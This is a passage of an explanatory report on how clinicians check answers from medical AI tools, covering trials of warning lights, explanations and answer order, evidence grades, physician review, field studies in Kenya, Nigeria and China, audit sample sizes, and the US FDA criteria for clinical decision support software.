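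Researchers will find it harder to study skills that trainees never learn than skills that fade, because those trainees have no earlier score for comparison. They could randomly select some training programmes to require residents to write down their own assessment before opening an AI tool, then test residents from all the programmes without AI a year later. Comparing this year's residents with those of 2021 would be easier but less reliable, because their training also differed in many other ways, partly because of the pandemic.

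In Dratsch's study, the least experienced readers were the easiest to mislead, and early-career clinicians ask OpenEvidence the most questions. So far, doctors have tended to become harder to mislead as they gain experience. But Dratsch's radiologists read their mammograms before AI answer tools were common, and the physicians in the Columbia study, who had practised for six years on average by mid-2024, did most of their training before ChatGPT existed. A doctor who spends the next six years with an AI tool always open will have as many years of experience, but may have had less practice at working out answers alone.

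## Interface changes meant to improve checking

A change to how a tool displays answers reaches every user at once, including clinicians who will never take a course. Some designs, such as source previews and atomic fact-checking, help clinicians find the passage behind a claim faster. Others tell clinicians which answers to check, give them reasoning to test, ask them to form their own view first, or do part of the checking for them. Randomised trials have tested warning signals, explanations, and whether clinicians should form their own view before or after seeing the AI's answer, all using written cases. Evidence grades and expert review are already available in commercial tools but have been studied far less.

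### Warning signals

A warning signal should help clinicians decide whether to check an answer. A clinician with time to check one answer in five can use the signal to choose the answers most likely to be wrong.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), the Lahore team that ran the planted-error trial, tested such a signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the vignettes. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, orange or green light. They scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the control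 group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Both groups received the same wrong advice, so better advice for one group can't explain the gap, as it could in the team's earlier trial. If the score weights all six cases equally and the cues had no effect on the three sound recommendations, the cues raised scores on the flawed ones by about 15 points. But the cues may also have changed how physicians responded to sound advice, for example if a red light made a physician reject it. The interval also includes gains too small to matter.

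ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registration gives the rule for the light. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings. The light is red if the average falls below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it is higher but under 100%, and green only at 100%. GPT-5.1 also gave the recommendation, so only the other two raters are independent of it. The table applies the rule to invented ratings, assuming a benchmark accuracy of 85%.

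| Recommendation | Three ratings | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, and every model is certain | 100, 100, 100 | 100% | Green |
| Sound, with slight doubts | 95, 90, 95 | 93% | Orange |
| Wrong, and one model notices | 100, 100, 50 | 83% | Red |
| Wrong, and no model notices | 95, 95, 95 | 95% | Orange |

One low rating can be enough for a red light. If two models give ratings of 100%, any rating below 55% from the third brings the average under 85%. Averaging therefore helps when a single model is overconfident, but not when all three share an error, such as an outdated dose that is common in their training literature. If each model misses 30% of errors, all three will miss 2.7% of them when their misses are independent and 30% when they always miss the same ones.

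The light may work less well in practice than it did in the trial. GPT-5.1 has a good chance of flagging a recommendation that researchers have altered, because it would have answered differently, but it is less likely to flag its own mistakes. The threshold also rises with the model's benchmark accuracy, so a more accurate model would set off more warnings for the same ratings. An average rating of 95% gives an orange light if the benchmark accuracy is 85%, but a red one if it is 97%.

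The trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure, because the same physicians saw both. Reading that ChatGPT is sometimes wrong may have made them more careful on every case, whatever colour the light was. To separate the effects, researchers would need four groups: one shown neither cue, one shown only the accuracy figure, one shown only the light, and one shown both. The answer matters to hospitals because displaying an accuracy figure costs almost nothing, while producing the light would require running three models on every answer.

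### Explanations

An explanation should help clinicians judge whether the advice fits the patient, because they can look for a step in the tool's reasoning that conflicts with the case.

Early interfaces explained image diagnoses by marking the parts of the picture that had influenced the software. In a 2023 trial using vignettes of hospital patients, Jabbour and colleagues found that such explanations did not undo the harm of systematically biased AI advice. Explanations also added little to good advice in an experiment described in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction and to 88.5% when they also saw an explanation, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Doctors can rarely tell from a marked region why the software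 preferred one disease to another.

LLMs can give reasons in words, which are easier to dispute. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans, typing the diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. The researchers left GPT-4's own mistakes in the advice. The last column covers cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong.

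| Format of the advice | GPT-4's diagnosis right | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI (95% confidence interval) | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 15 of 20 | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood | 13 of 20 | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

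For the list of five, the table counts only the top diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The last column supports this only when reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists followed wrong advice as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a diagnosis alone. They also followed 94.0% of correct diagnoses that came with a faulty explanation, compared with 90.8% of those with a sound one. Faulty explanations should have made them more hesitant if they were checking the reasoning closely, although a radiologist who already knows the diagnosis may not care how the model reached it.

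Better advice accounts for some of the 7.2-point advantage over the bare diagnosis. Asking GPT-4 to reason in steps made it right on one more case in 20, which alone could account for up to about 5 points. When the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct, radiologists with step-by-step reasoning still had about 1.7 times the odds of a right diagnosis. But the researchers found no significant effect when they included only cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. That is a demanding test because it leaves out the cases in which the formats differed most. The step-by-step format probably helped radiologists use good advice, but there is little sign that it helped them reject bad advice.

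The result for lists is more worrying because doctors routinely think in lists of possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diseases looks complete, so the reader stops considering others. The list format may therefore make the problem of omissions worse. The 80% figure needs some caution because GPT-4 was wrong on different cases in each format, and those in the list format may have been harder to judge. The study also used a February 2024 version of the model, and newer models make fewer and possibly subtler mistakes.

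*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a wider review of AI and medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. An explanation that makes checking easier, for example by pointing to a laboratory value the doctor can look up, may therefore help more than one that only makes the answer more persuasive.

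### Who answers first

A tool can also hold back its answer until the clinician has written their own, so clinicians don't have to remember to form a view before reading the tool's.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-first and AI-second use among 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. They used a version of GPT-4 with special instructions to act as a collaborator. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group saw its analysis before giving their own. The 43 in the AI-second group worked through each vignette with ordinary resources, pasted the case and their answers into the system, and then revised or kept those answers. The system could also produce a table showing where the two analyses agreed and differed, with a critique of each diagnosis.

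Physicians averaged 75% before seeing any AI output, 82% with the AI second and 85% with the AI first. The 3.0-point gap between AI-first and AI-second could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect differences of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

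These scores favour showing the AI's answer early, but they measure average benefit. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show which order leaves clinicians better able to reject wrong advice. It does give some evidence of harm. In the AI-second group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after the physician saw the AI's analysis, though they rose in 52. The trial can't provide the same count for the AI-first group, because those physicians gave no answer before seeing the AI's.

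Other studies also have conflicting results. In the Columbia study, physicians who saw the AI's diagnosis first were more likely to miss every case that the AI got wrong. Spitzer and colleagues, however, cite an earlier trial in which suggestions improved GPs' accuracy when given before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but barely helped afterwards.

When the clinician went first, the model did not always ignore the physician's answers in its own analysis, although the designers had told it to. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of AI-second cases and 3% of AI-first cases. As with a suggestive prompt, the AI's agreement is then weaker evidence that the physician is right. Software could avoid this by sending the model only the case and hiding its answer until the clinician has finished. A few participants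 in the AI-second group did something similar by mistake when they pasted in the vignette without their answers.

In one exchange, a physician in the AI-first group caught an error without needing a citation, because the patient's details were on the same screen. The AI had stated that the patient had a fever, and the physician replied that there was no fever in the vignette. The recorded temperature was 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F, and the AI acknowledged the error.

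Answering first resembles cognitive forcing, which uses prompts such as "What else could this be?" to make a person stop and reconsider. These prompts are easy to add, but they failed in an earlier trial with students. Experienced clinicians could respond differently, because a student who knows few alternative diagnoses may have nothing to reconsider. A product that relies on such prompts still needs its own test.

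### Grades for the evidence

OpenEvidence's EvidenceGrade, launched in July 2026, assigns grades from A to D to the papers an answer is based on. It should help clinicians judge a study's quality, which takes time and some training in research methods.

According to TechTarget, the system first checks whether the question comes down to a clear claim about evidence, and skips simple definitions and tasks such as summarising. It then rates each cited paper for quality, certainty and relevance. An A means the evidence used rigorous systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the studies on a question. A D can mean it comes from animals or laboratory work. Daniel Nadler told Fierce Healthcare that the model assesses the studies' design, how consistent and precise their results are, and how directly they apply to the question.

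The company built the system on GRADE, a framework that guideline authors use to rate their certainty in a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. According to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*, the framework "cannot be implemented mechanically", and two people who assess the same evidence can reasonably reach different conclusions. An automated grade can still be useful, since a busy doctor's alternative is usually no appraisal at all. But the letter grade is a model's judgement, and the clinician sees it without the discussion that a guideline panel would have recorded.

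The grade can show a doctor that a confidently worded sentence rests on a study in mice. The relevance rating might also have flagged research that did not fit the question, as in the Wisconsin miscarriage example. But a paper's grade does not reliably show whether the paper contains the claim. For example, a review of blood-pressure drugs keeps its A rating even when the tool cites it for a kidney dose that it never mentions. A good grade might even discourage a doctor from opening such a source, because the hard part of the appraisal appears to be done.

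The system does not grade some of the simple lookups that physicians often make outside their own field, so grades may also be missing where clinicians most need help. But OpenEvidence says in its press release that the feature works "on every answer". The release reports no test of whether the grades are accurate or improve doctors' decisions.

### Review by other physicians

Doximity, a professional network for US doctors, has physicians review answers from its AI tool, Doximity Ask, through a programme called PeerCheck. Regina Benjamin, a former US Surgeon General, is one of the programme's two editors in chief. At the launch, Doximity said reviewers would assess answers for accuracy, strength of evidence and possible bias. It now claims more than 11,000 physician experts on its product page. Doximity displays the reviewer's name and the date of the last review above each validated answer.

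This design tries to catch errors before the clinician reads the answer. In the safeguard formula, it would lower *e*, the share of answers that are wrong, rather than improve the clinician's check. A specialist reviewer can notice a missing warning, which no citation or evidence grade would reveal. This review may help most with questions that have no clear guideline. In an article from Fox Chase Cancer Center, a PeerCheck reviewer named Cohn describes balancing caution with practical support on such questions.

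OpenEvidence and Doximity disagree about what makes an AI answer trustworthy. OpenEvidence argues that an answer is only as trustworthy as the evidence behind it, and that doctors have to take the result on faith when reviewers approve answers in private. This criticism is only partly fair to PeerCheck, which names its reviewers, although a name doesn't show what the reviewer checked. Doximity argues that trustworthy clinical AI requires physician oversight. But Louis-Antoine Mullie, its head of clinical AI, also writes in *How Doximity Ask Answers Clinical Questions* (2026) that reliability depends partly on whether a physician can see where an answer came from and evaluate the evidence.

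Both companies cite NOHARM. OpenEvidence reports how often the participating physicians chose its tool, but warns that the benchmark results have not been peer reviewed. Doximity says that its tool ranked first overall for safety and that the findings reinforce its belief in physician oversight. These results reflect physicians' preferences and the quality of the answers on those cases, but they don't show whether physician review or grades reduce the number of wrong answers clinicians accept. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the same tool with and without physician review, or with and without grades.

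### What the designs cost in time and attention

A coloured light takes a second to read, but the checks it prompts take much longer. Suppose 1,000 answers include 50 errors that the clinician would not recognise unaided, the light turns red for 80% of those errors and 20% of the right answers, and a ten-minute check exposes 60% of errors.

| Invented plan | Checks | Hours | Errors found | Hours per error found |
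|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every answer | 1,000 | 167 | 30 | 5.6 |
| Check only red answers | 230 | 38 | 24 | 1.6 |

With the light, clinicians save more than three quarters of the checking time but no longer catch six of the 30 errors. This is worthwhile if they would otherwise check answers at random, but less so if the lack of a red light stops a careful pharmacist from looking up a dangerous dose. In this example, 190 of the 230 red lights are also false alarms, and clinicians who keep finding nothing wrong may start to ignore the lights.

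Explanations take time to read. In the radiology study, the step-by-step advice averaged 189 words, while the diagnosis alone averaged 63. At 240 words a minute, the longer version takes about half a minute more to read, which adds up to 21 minutes for someone who asks 40 questions a month. The list of five diagnoses was even longer, at 209 words, and did not clearly improve accuracy.

Physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial took 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded participants who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. At that rate, answering first would add about an hour a month for a doctor who asks 40 questions. Most questions to an AI answer tool are simpler than a diagnostic vignette, so the added time would probably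 be less, but a doctor who only wants to confirm a dose may resent having to type a guess first. A tool could require a first answer only for diagnoses and high-risk treatments.

Evidence grades take little time to read but more attention than they seem to. OpenEvidence answers have an average of 33 references, so a doctor could see 33 letter grades and still have to work out which papers support the sentence that matters. A grade beside each claim would be easier to use than a grade beside each paper.

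Expert review takes almost none of the reader's time because reviewers do the checking, but they can check only so many answers. If a service received 28 million questions a month, as OpenEvidence did in June 2026, each of 11,000 reviewers would have to check about 2,500 answers a month to cover every question. Doximity says it aims PeerCheck at the questions doctors ask most. A reviewed answer on the usual dose of a common drug can serve thousands of readers, but an answer about a patient with failing kidneys who takes four other medicines may not have been reviewed.

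## What is known from routine care, and how a hospital can measure it

Evidence from routine care would have to show how often the answers clinicians receive are wrong, how often clinicians open the sources, and how often they stop a wrong answer before it reaches a patient. The third rate can't be calculated from the first two, because a clinician can also reject a wrong answer from memory or after asking a pharmacist. The *JAMA* usage study counted users and questions, so it doesn't provide any of these rates.

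To find these numbers, someone has to judge real answers and then see what the clinician did next. The field studies that come closest tested AI systems that draft documents, comment on a clinician's plan or interview patients before a consultation. None of them measured how often clinicians opened a cited source.

### What clinicians report about checking

Between January and March 2026, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues surveyed doctors, nurses and public health specialists at a large teaching hospital in Timișoara, Romania, about how much AI-written text they check (*Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, 2026). They invited 315 people and analysed 126 responses. Of these respondents, 56 used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week, mostly ChatGPT and mostly for referral letters and discharge summaries.

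These 56 users said they checked an average of 70% of the AI's outputs line by line. Thirty-six of them (64%) had seen at least one error that could have affected a patient if it had entered the record. Users who trusted the AI more reported checking less (a correlation of −0.31). Users who had seen such an error said they checked 74% of outputs, compared with 64% among those who hadn't. This may be because seeing an error makes people more careful, but people who check more also find more errors.

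The 70% is self-reported, and busy staff may overestimate how much they check. The 64% isn't an error rate, because someone who meets one error a year counts the same as someone who meets one every week. It also leaves out users who met an error but didn't notice it.

Documentation is also a different task from answering clinical questions. A doctor checking a discharge letter can compare it with the record of a patient they have treated, but a doctor asking about an unfamiliar drug has to find and read a source. The Romanian figure is therefore weak evidence of how often clinicians open citations. The closest counts come from the experiments with members of the public, who opened or hovered over sources for about 10% to 28% of answers.

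### Warnings during real consultations

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult to check its clinicians' work. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a one-year internship. As a clinician fills in a patient's record, AI Consult sends the entries to GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, yellow marks advice that the clinician can choose to open, and red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge. Clinicians can ignore the warning, so they still have to judge whether the AI is right.

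In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits from January to April 2025. Penda had given the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it. The table covers the main study period, from March onwards. Its last two columns are calculated from the published relative and absolute reductions.

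| Type of error | Visits needed to avoid one error | Implied error rate without the tool | Implied error rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 11.3 | 28% | 19% |
| Tests | 27.8 | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 18.1 | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13.9 | 57% | 49% |

The tool reduced errors, but reviewers still found a treatment error in about half the visits. The exact rates are uncertain because physicians reviewing the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, and several of its employees are among the authors.

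Managers at Penda used its logs to track the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the AI's last rating of some part of the visit was still red. The software also ran silently for clinicians without the tool, so managers could calculate the same figure for them. At first the share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who saw the warnings were hardly acting on them. Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, coached its clinicians and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

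This measure counts compliance with the AI, so it doesn't distinguish a clinician who rightly overrules a bad warning from one who ignores a good one. Physicians found treatment errors twice as often when the final verdict on treatment was red (68% of visits) as when it was green (34%), but a clinician who took green to mean safe would still have missed the errors in that 34%.

A later trial at Penda had experts judge the AI's warnings. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that they enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. *Nature Medicine* published the results on 26 June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). Treatment failed within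 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without AI. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of AI, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial found no clear effect on patients. However, expert reviewers rated the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans higher.

Family physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts.

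| Experts' view of the alert | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Only 82 alerts were neutral or worse, so at least 634 of the unjustified responses were to sound advice. The main problem in these clinics was that clinicians didn't fully act on sound advice.

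Only the 42 unsafe or inappropriate alerts can show whether clinicians reject bad advice. With 42 cases, a catch rate of 65% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so even a trial of this size can measure that rate only roughly. Reviewing red alerts also misses the mistakes that the AI marked green.

### Telling good suggestions from bad

The Nigerian clinic study, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, gives the most direct field estimate of how well health workers filter an AI's suggestions. In the study, 21 health workers received an average of about 3.8 suggested changes from the LLM for each of 660 patients. Physicians examined the same patients and wrote their own plans. The researchers used GPT-5 to classify whether each suggestion would bring the health worker's plan closer to the physician's. About 53% would have, 35% would have moved it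 further away, and the direction of the rest was unclear.

Health workers followed 34% of the suggestions. Dividing the suggestions they followed by the suggestions they received shows how selective they were.

| Kind of suggestion | Followed if it moved the plan closer | Followed if it moved the plan further away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
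| All, including history and examination | 37% | 34% |

Overall, clinicians followed unhelpful suggestions almost as often as helpful ones. They were better at telling the two apart for prescriptions and advice to patients, but barely did so for laboratory tests. A hospital that reported only the bottom row would miss these differences.

In one case, a health worker misapplied a sound LLM suggestion to confirm that a malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The health worker removed the test from the plan but kept the malaria drug. The patient's test later came back positive, so the drug was right, but the revised plan no longer included the test needed to confirm that.

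The physician's plan is an imperfect standard. Physicians, like the health workers, failed to order tests for most of the patients who turned out to have anaemia or a urinary infection. Nobody treated patients according to the health workers' plans, so a careless decision had no consequences. The health workers also had less training than doctors, and they received the LLM's suggestions without asking, whereas doctors choose to consult an answer tool. The result is good evidence that people reviewing an LLM's suggestions can be poor at filtering out the bad ones, but the percentages don't apply to doctors who use OpenEvidence.

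### Looking for copied content

Researchers can also look for signs that physicians copy what an AI has written. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial of PreA. This chatbot interviews patients before they see a specialist, then gives the specialist a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial randomised patients at two hospitals in western China to use PreA alone, with help from staff, or not at all. The analysis covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists.

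Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each PreA report. Their consultations lasted 3.1 minutes when patients had used PreA alone, compared with 4.4 minutes without it. Copying the report would have been tempting with so little time, so the researchers tested whether a classifier could distinguish notes by specialists who had received a report from notes by those who hadn't. It scored an F1 of 0.57, which they describe as near random and as compelling evidence against direct copying.

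The result makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence about whether specialists accept errors. If 5% of the reports contained a wrong diagnosis and specialists accepted every one, the other 95% of notes would be unaffected, and a classifier that tests for a general difference between the two groups could easily miss the change.

Tao and colleagues also compared PreA's reports with the specialists' notes. The diagnoses agreed in 66.7% of cases. Outright disagreement was rare, ranging from 2.8% to 5.7% across history, diagnosis and tests. In the remaining cases, the specialist had left that part of the note blank. Where the two agreed, the specialist may have reached the same conclusion independently or followed PreA's report. To measure how well specialists catch PreA's errors, the researchers would have had to identify the wrong reports and count how many the specialists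 corrected.

### Reviewing a sample of real answers

A hospital can get this count for its own answer tool by reviewing a random sample of the answers its clinicians received. The reviewers need the question, the answer and the cited passages as they appeared at the time. A pharmacist can judge doses and interactions, and a medical librarian can judge whether the passages support the claims and whether the search missed an important study.

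The reviewer first judges the answer without knowing what the clinician did, then opens the patient's record to see whether the clinician's decision followed the answer. The reviewer sorts each wrong answer into one of three groups: the clinician followed it, the clinician did something else, or the record contains no related decision. The last group may be large, since clinicians also ask questions out of curiosity or to prepare for a meeting. A clinician who did something else may not have noticed the error, so it is worth talking briefly with a few of the clinicians in that group.

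The number of wrong answers needed to estimate the catch rate depends on the expected rate *p* and the acceptable margin of error *m*:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*².

The value 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. In the CORA study, physicians kept a right answer against wrong advice about 65% of the time (their RSR). If a hospital expects a similar rate and wants to measure it to within 10 percentage points, it needs about 88 wrong answers (*n* = 1.96² × 0.65 × 0.35 / 0.10²). Reviewers have to read many more answers than that to find 88 wrong ones.

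| Share of answers that are wrong | Answers to review | Time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 880 | 147 hours |
| 5% | 1,760 | 293 hours |
| 2.5% | 3,520 | 587 hours |

A better tool is therefore harder to audit. The table also assumes that every wrong answer led to a decision in the record. If only half did, the number of answers to review doubles. Wrong answers given to the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, which raises the number again. If each clinician received four wrong answers and the correlation between their outcomes is 0.2, the hospital needs about 141 wrong answers instead of 88, or 1.6 times as many.

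The same review gives a more precise estimate of how many errors get through. If 88 of 880 answers are wrong and clinicians follow 31 of those, 3.5% of all answers become undetected errors, with a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. Hospital managers may care more about this number than about the catch rate, because it also falls when the tool improves. The 792 correct answers show how often clinicians reject good advice.

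A small audit can make a tool look safer than it is. Before Penda introduced its current tool, its quality team reviewed 100 cases from an earlier version and found no unsafe responses in the 99 it could assess. The true rate of unsafe responses could still have been as high as about 3%, by the 3/*n* rule of thumb.

Reviewers miss errors too, which can make clinicians' catch rate look higher than it is. Suppose clinicians catch 65 of 100 wrong answers. If reviewers recognise all of those 65 but only 20 of the 35 that clinicians missed, the apparent catch rate is 65 out of 85, or 76%, rather than the true 65%. A second reviewer can read part of the sample to show how much the two agree, but this won't reveal wrong answers that both consider correct.

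Reviewers who work from records may also judge a plan differently from someone who has met the patient, as they did in the Nigerian study. For the same 59 patients, the academic physicians, who worked from records, found that LLM comments reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The clinic physicians, who had met the patients, found a reduction of 4 points, which could be due to chance. The academic physicians also had more training, which may explain part of the difference.

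A hospital could use an LLM to review thousands of answers cheaply, but should be careful about letting it decide which ones are correct. In the first Penda study, AI Consult reduced treatment errors by 21.5% when GPT-4.1 was the rater and by 12.7% when physicians were. Korom and colleagues suggest that notes written to satisfy one LLM's checks may also score well with another. It is safer to have the LLM flag suspicious answers for a pharmacist, who also reads a random sample of the rest.

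### Logs, simulations and incident reports

Usage logs can show how often clinicians open sources, which corresponds to *c* in the safeguard formula. The estimate can use every answer, right or wrong, so 880 answers would be enough to estimate a rate of 30% to within about 3 percentage points. A useful log records when the answer appeared, which sources the clinician opened, for how long, and whether they opened them before prescribing. The tool's supplier usually holds this information, so the hospital has to ask for access when it signs the contract.

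A tool's log can record which sources clinicians opened, but not whether they read them. It also misses checks made elsewhere, such as those by the many German trainees who used a standard reference instead. The log is more informative when the hospital combines it with the sampled review. If clinicians opened a source for 30% of all answers but only 15% of the wrong ones, they are checking the wrong answers less often than the rest.

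Logs should also record what the clinician saw. During AI Consult's first weeks at Penda, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the system had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and a new assessment of the child's breathing. Investigators could not tell whether the clinician had seen the alerts, because the system did not yet record whether clinicians acknowledged them and did not display them reliably.

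In a simulation, a hospital can supply wrong answers itself instead of spending a long time searching for them. If 44 clinicians each work through 20 answers, two of them wrong, the exercise produces the 88 errors needed under the formula, before any allowance for clustering. It should run on a training copy of the tool, away from patients. The hospital can use errors from its own sampled review, which are more realistic than ones an educator invents. Because the clinicians will know they are taking part in an exercise, their catch rate is more likely to reflect their ability to catch errors than their usual practice on a busy ward.

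Incident reports are the cheapest way to count errors, but they also miss the most. In Nigeria, health workers reported an LLM error in 0.5% of 642 encounters, or about three. When they left the study, 10 of the 18 who answered said that the LLM's output had contained errors. The researchers suspect that workers reported fewer errors because the form required a written explanation. Penda recorded 12 patient safety reports during its first study, seven of them from the AI group. Over the same period, reviewers found treatment errors in about half of the visits they sampled. Many of those errors were too minor for a safety report, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

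Incident reports leave out the AI errors that clinicians miss, and may also leave out those they catch, because no patient was injured. A fall in reports may mean that the tool has improved, or that staff have stopped noticing or reporting errors. Reports can still reveal kinds of error that nobody had thought to look for. A hospital can then search its logs for each kind to find out how common it is.

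### When the clinician and the model make the same mistake

An audit of the tool's accuracy doesn't show whether clinicians can catch its errors. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (October 2026), Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser proposed that hospitals measure this before they adopt an LLM. Clinicians first record a diagnosis and plan for each case without help. The hospital then runs a fixed version of the model on the same information and compares both sets of answers with a standard it set beforehand.

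Their worked example, which uses illustrative numbers, has 1,000 cases.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The model could correct the clinician in 80 cases and mislead the clinician in 60. In another 15 cases, both are wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 cases (9.5% of 7.5% of 1,000). The actual number is 2.1 times as high because the clinician and the model tend to get the same cases wrong.

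This matters for *k*, the chance that a clinician recognises an error unaided. Clinicians in the example are right in 90.5% of all cases but in only 60 of the 75 that the model gets wrong, or 80%. The model's error may still get through in some of those 60 cases, because a clinician who would have been right alone may defer to the model. If clinicians kept their answer 65% of the time, as in the CORA study, they would stop about 39 of the model's 75 errors. The proposal therefore includes a second round in which clinicians see the model's output, so the hospital can count how many right answers they keep and how many wrong ones they correct.

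There are good reasons to expect clinicians and AI to make some of the same errors. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. They also cite evidence that mammograms that are hard for radiologists are also hard for AI. But a comparison on 2,133 vignettes found that physicians and LLMs differed more in their errors than LLMs did from one another, so a clinician may still be a better check on a model than a second model.

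The proposed test is very hard to pass. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, a limit of 1.2 times the number of shared errors expected by chance. They would reject a model that exceeds this limit and treat the result as inconclusive if its confidence interval spans it. In 1,000 cases the limit is about 8.6 shared errors, and a pair with fully independent errors would average 7.1. Because these numbers are so close, such a pair would pass only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000. Few hospitals could have experts judge 20,000 cases. A smaller audit can still detect a large overlap, and reading the shared errors one by one may reveal a common cause, such as an outdated local guideline.

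A hospital auditing an answer tool could draw its cases from questions that clinicians have put to the tool. An audit based on typical patients in the clinicians' own specialty would overestimate how many of the tool's errors they can recognise on unfamiliar questions. The hospital would have to repeat the audit after a major update, because a new version can be more accurate on average but make a larger share of its errors in areas where clinicians are weak.

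Amoei and colleagues recommend that a second clinician independently review every case in which the first clinician and the model disagree. In their example, that means reviewing 140 of 1,000 cases, which may be practical for serious diagnoses but not for every question about a dose. This review would also miss cases in which the clinician and the model give the same wrong answer.

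## What the law expects of the clinician's review

In the United States, software that advises clinicians can stay outside medical device regulation if, among other things, its developer designs it so that clinicians can check the advice. European Union law will require developers and hospitals to make human oversight possible, but only for high-risk tools, and those duties have not started yet. Neither system sets a minimum share of errors that clinicians have to catch. When a wrong answer harms a patient, a court may have to decide whether the clinician's check was good enough.

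### The four US criteria

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Software that meets all four criteria is not a medical device, so its developer doesn't need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. The FDA explains how it interprets the criteria in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, dated 29 January 2026.

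1. The software does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace. A single blood glucose result is acceptable, but the repeated readings of a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as studies and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing that person's judgement. Software that advises patients is a device.
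4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the recommendation when diagnosing or treating a patient.

The fourth criterion makes it a legal condition that the developer intends the software to let clinicians check its answers. A tool could therefore meet the criterion even if most of its users never open a source.

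### What the software has to show

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers tell clinicians four things:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the information it needs about a patient, and how to obtain it
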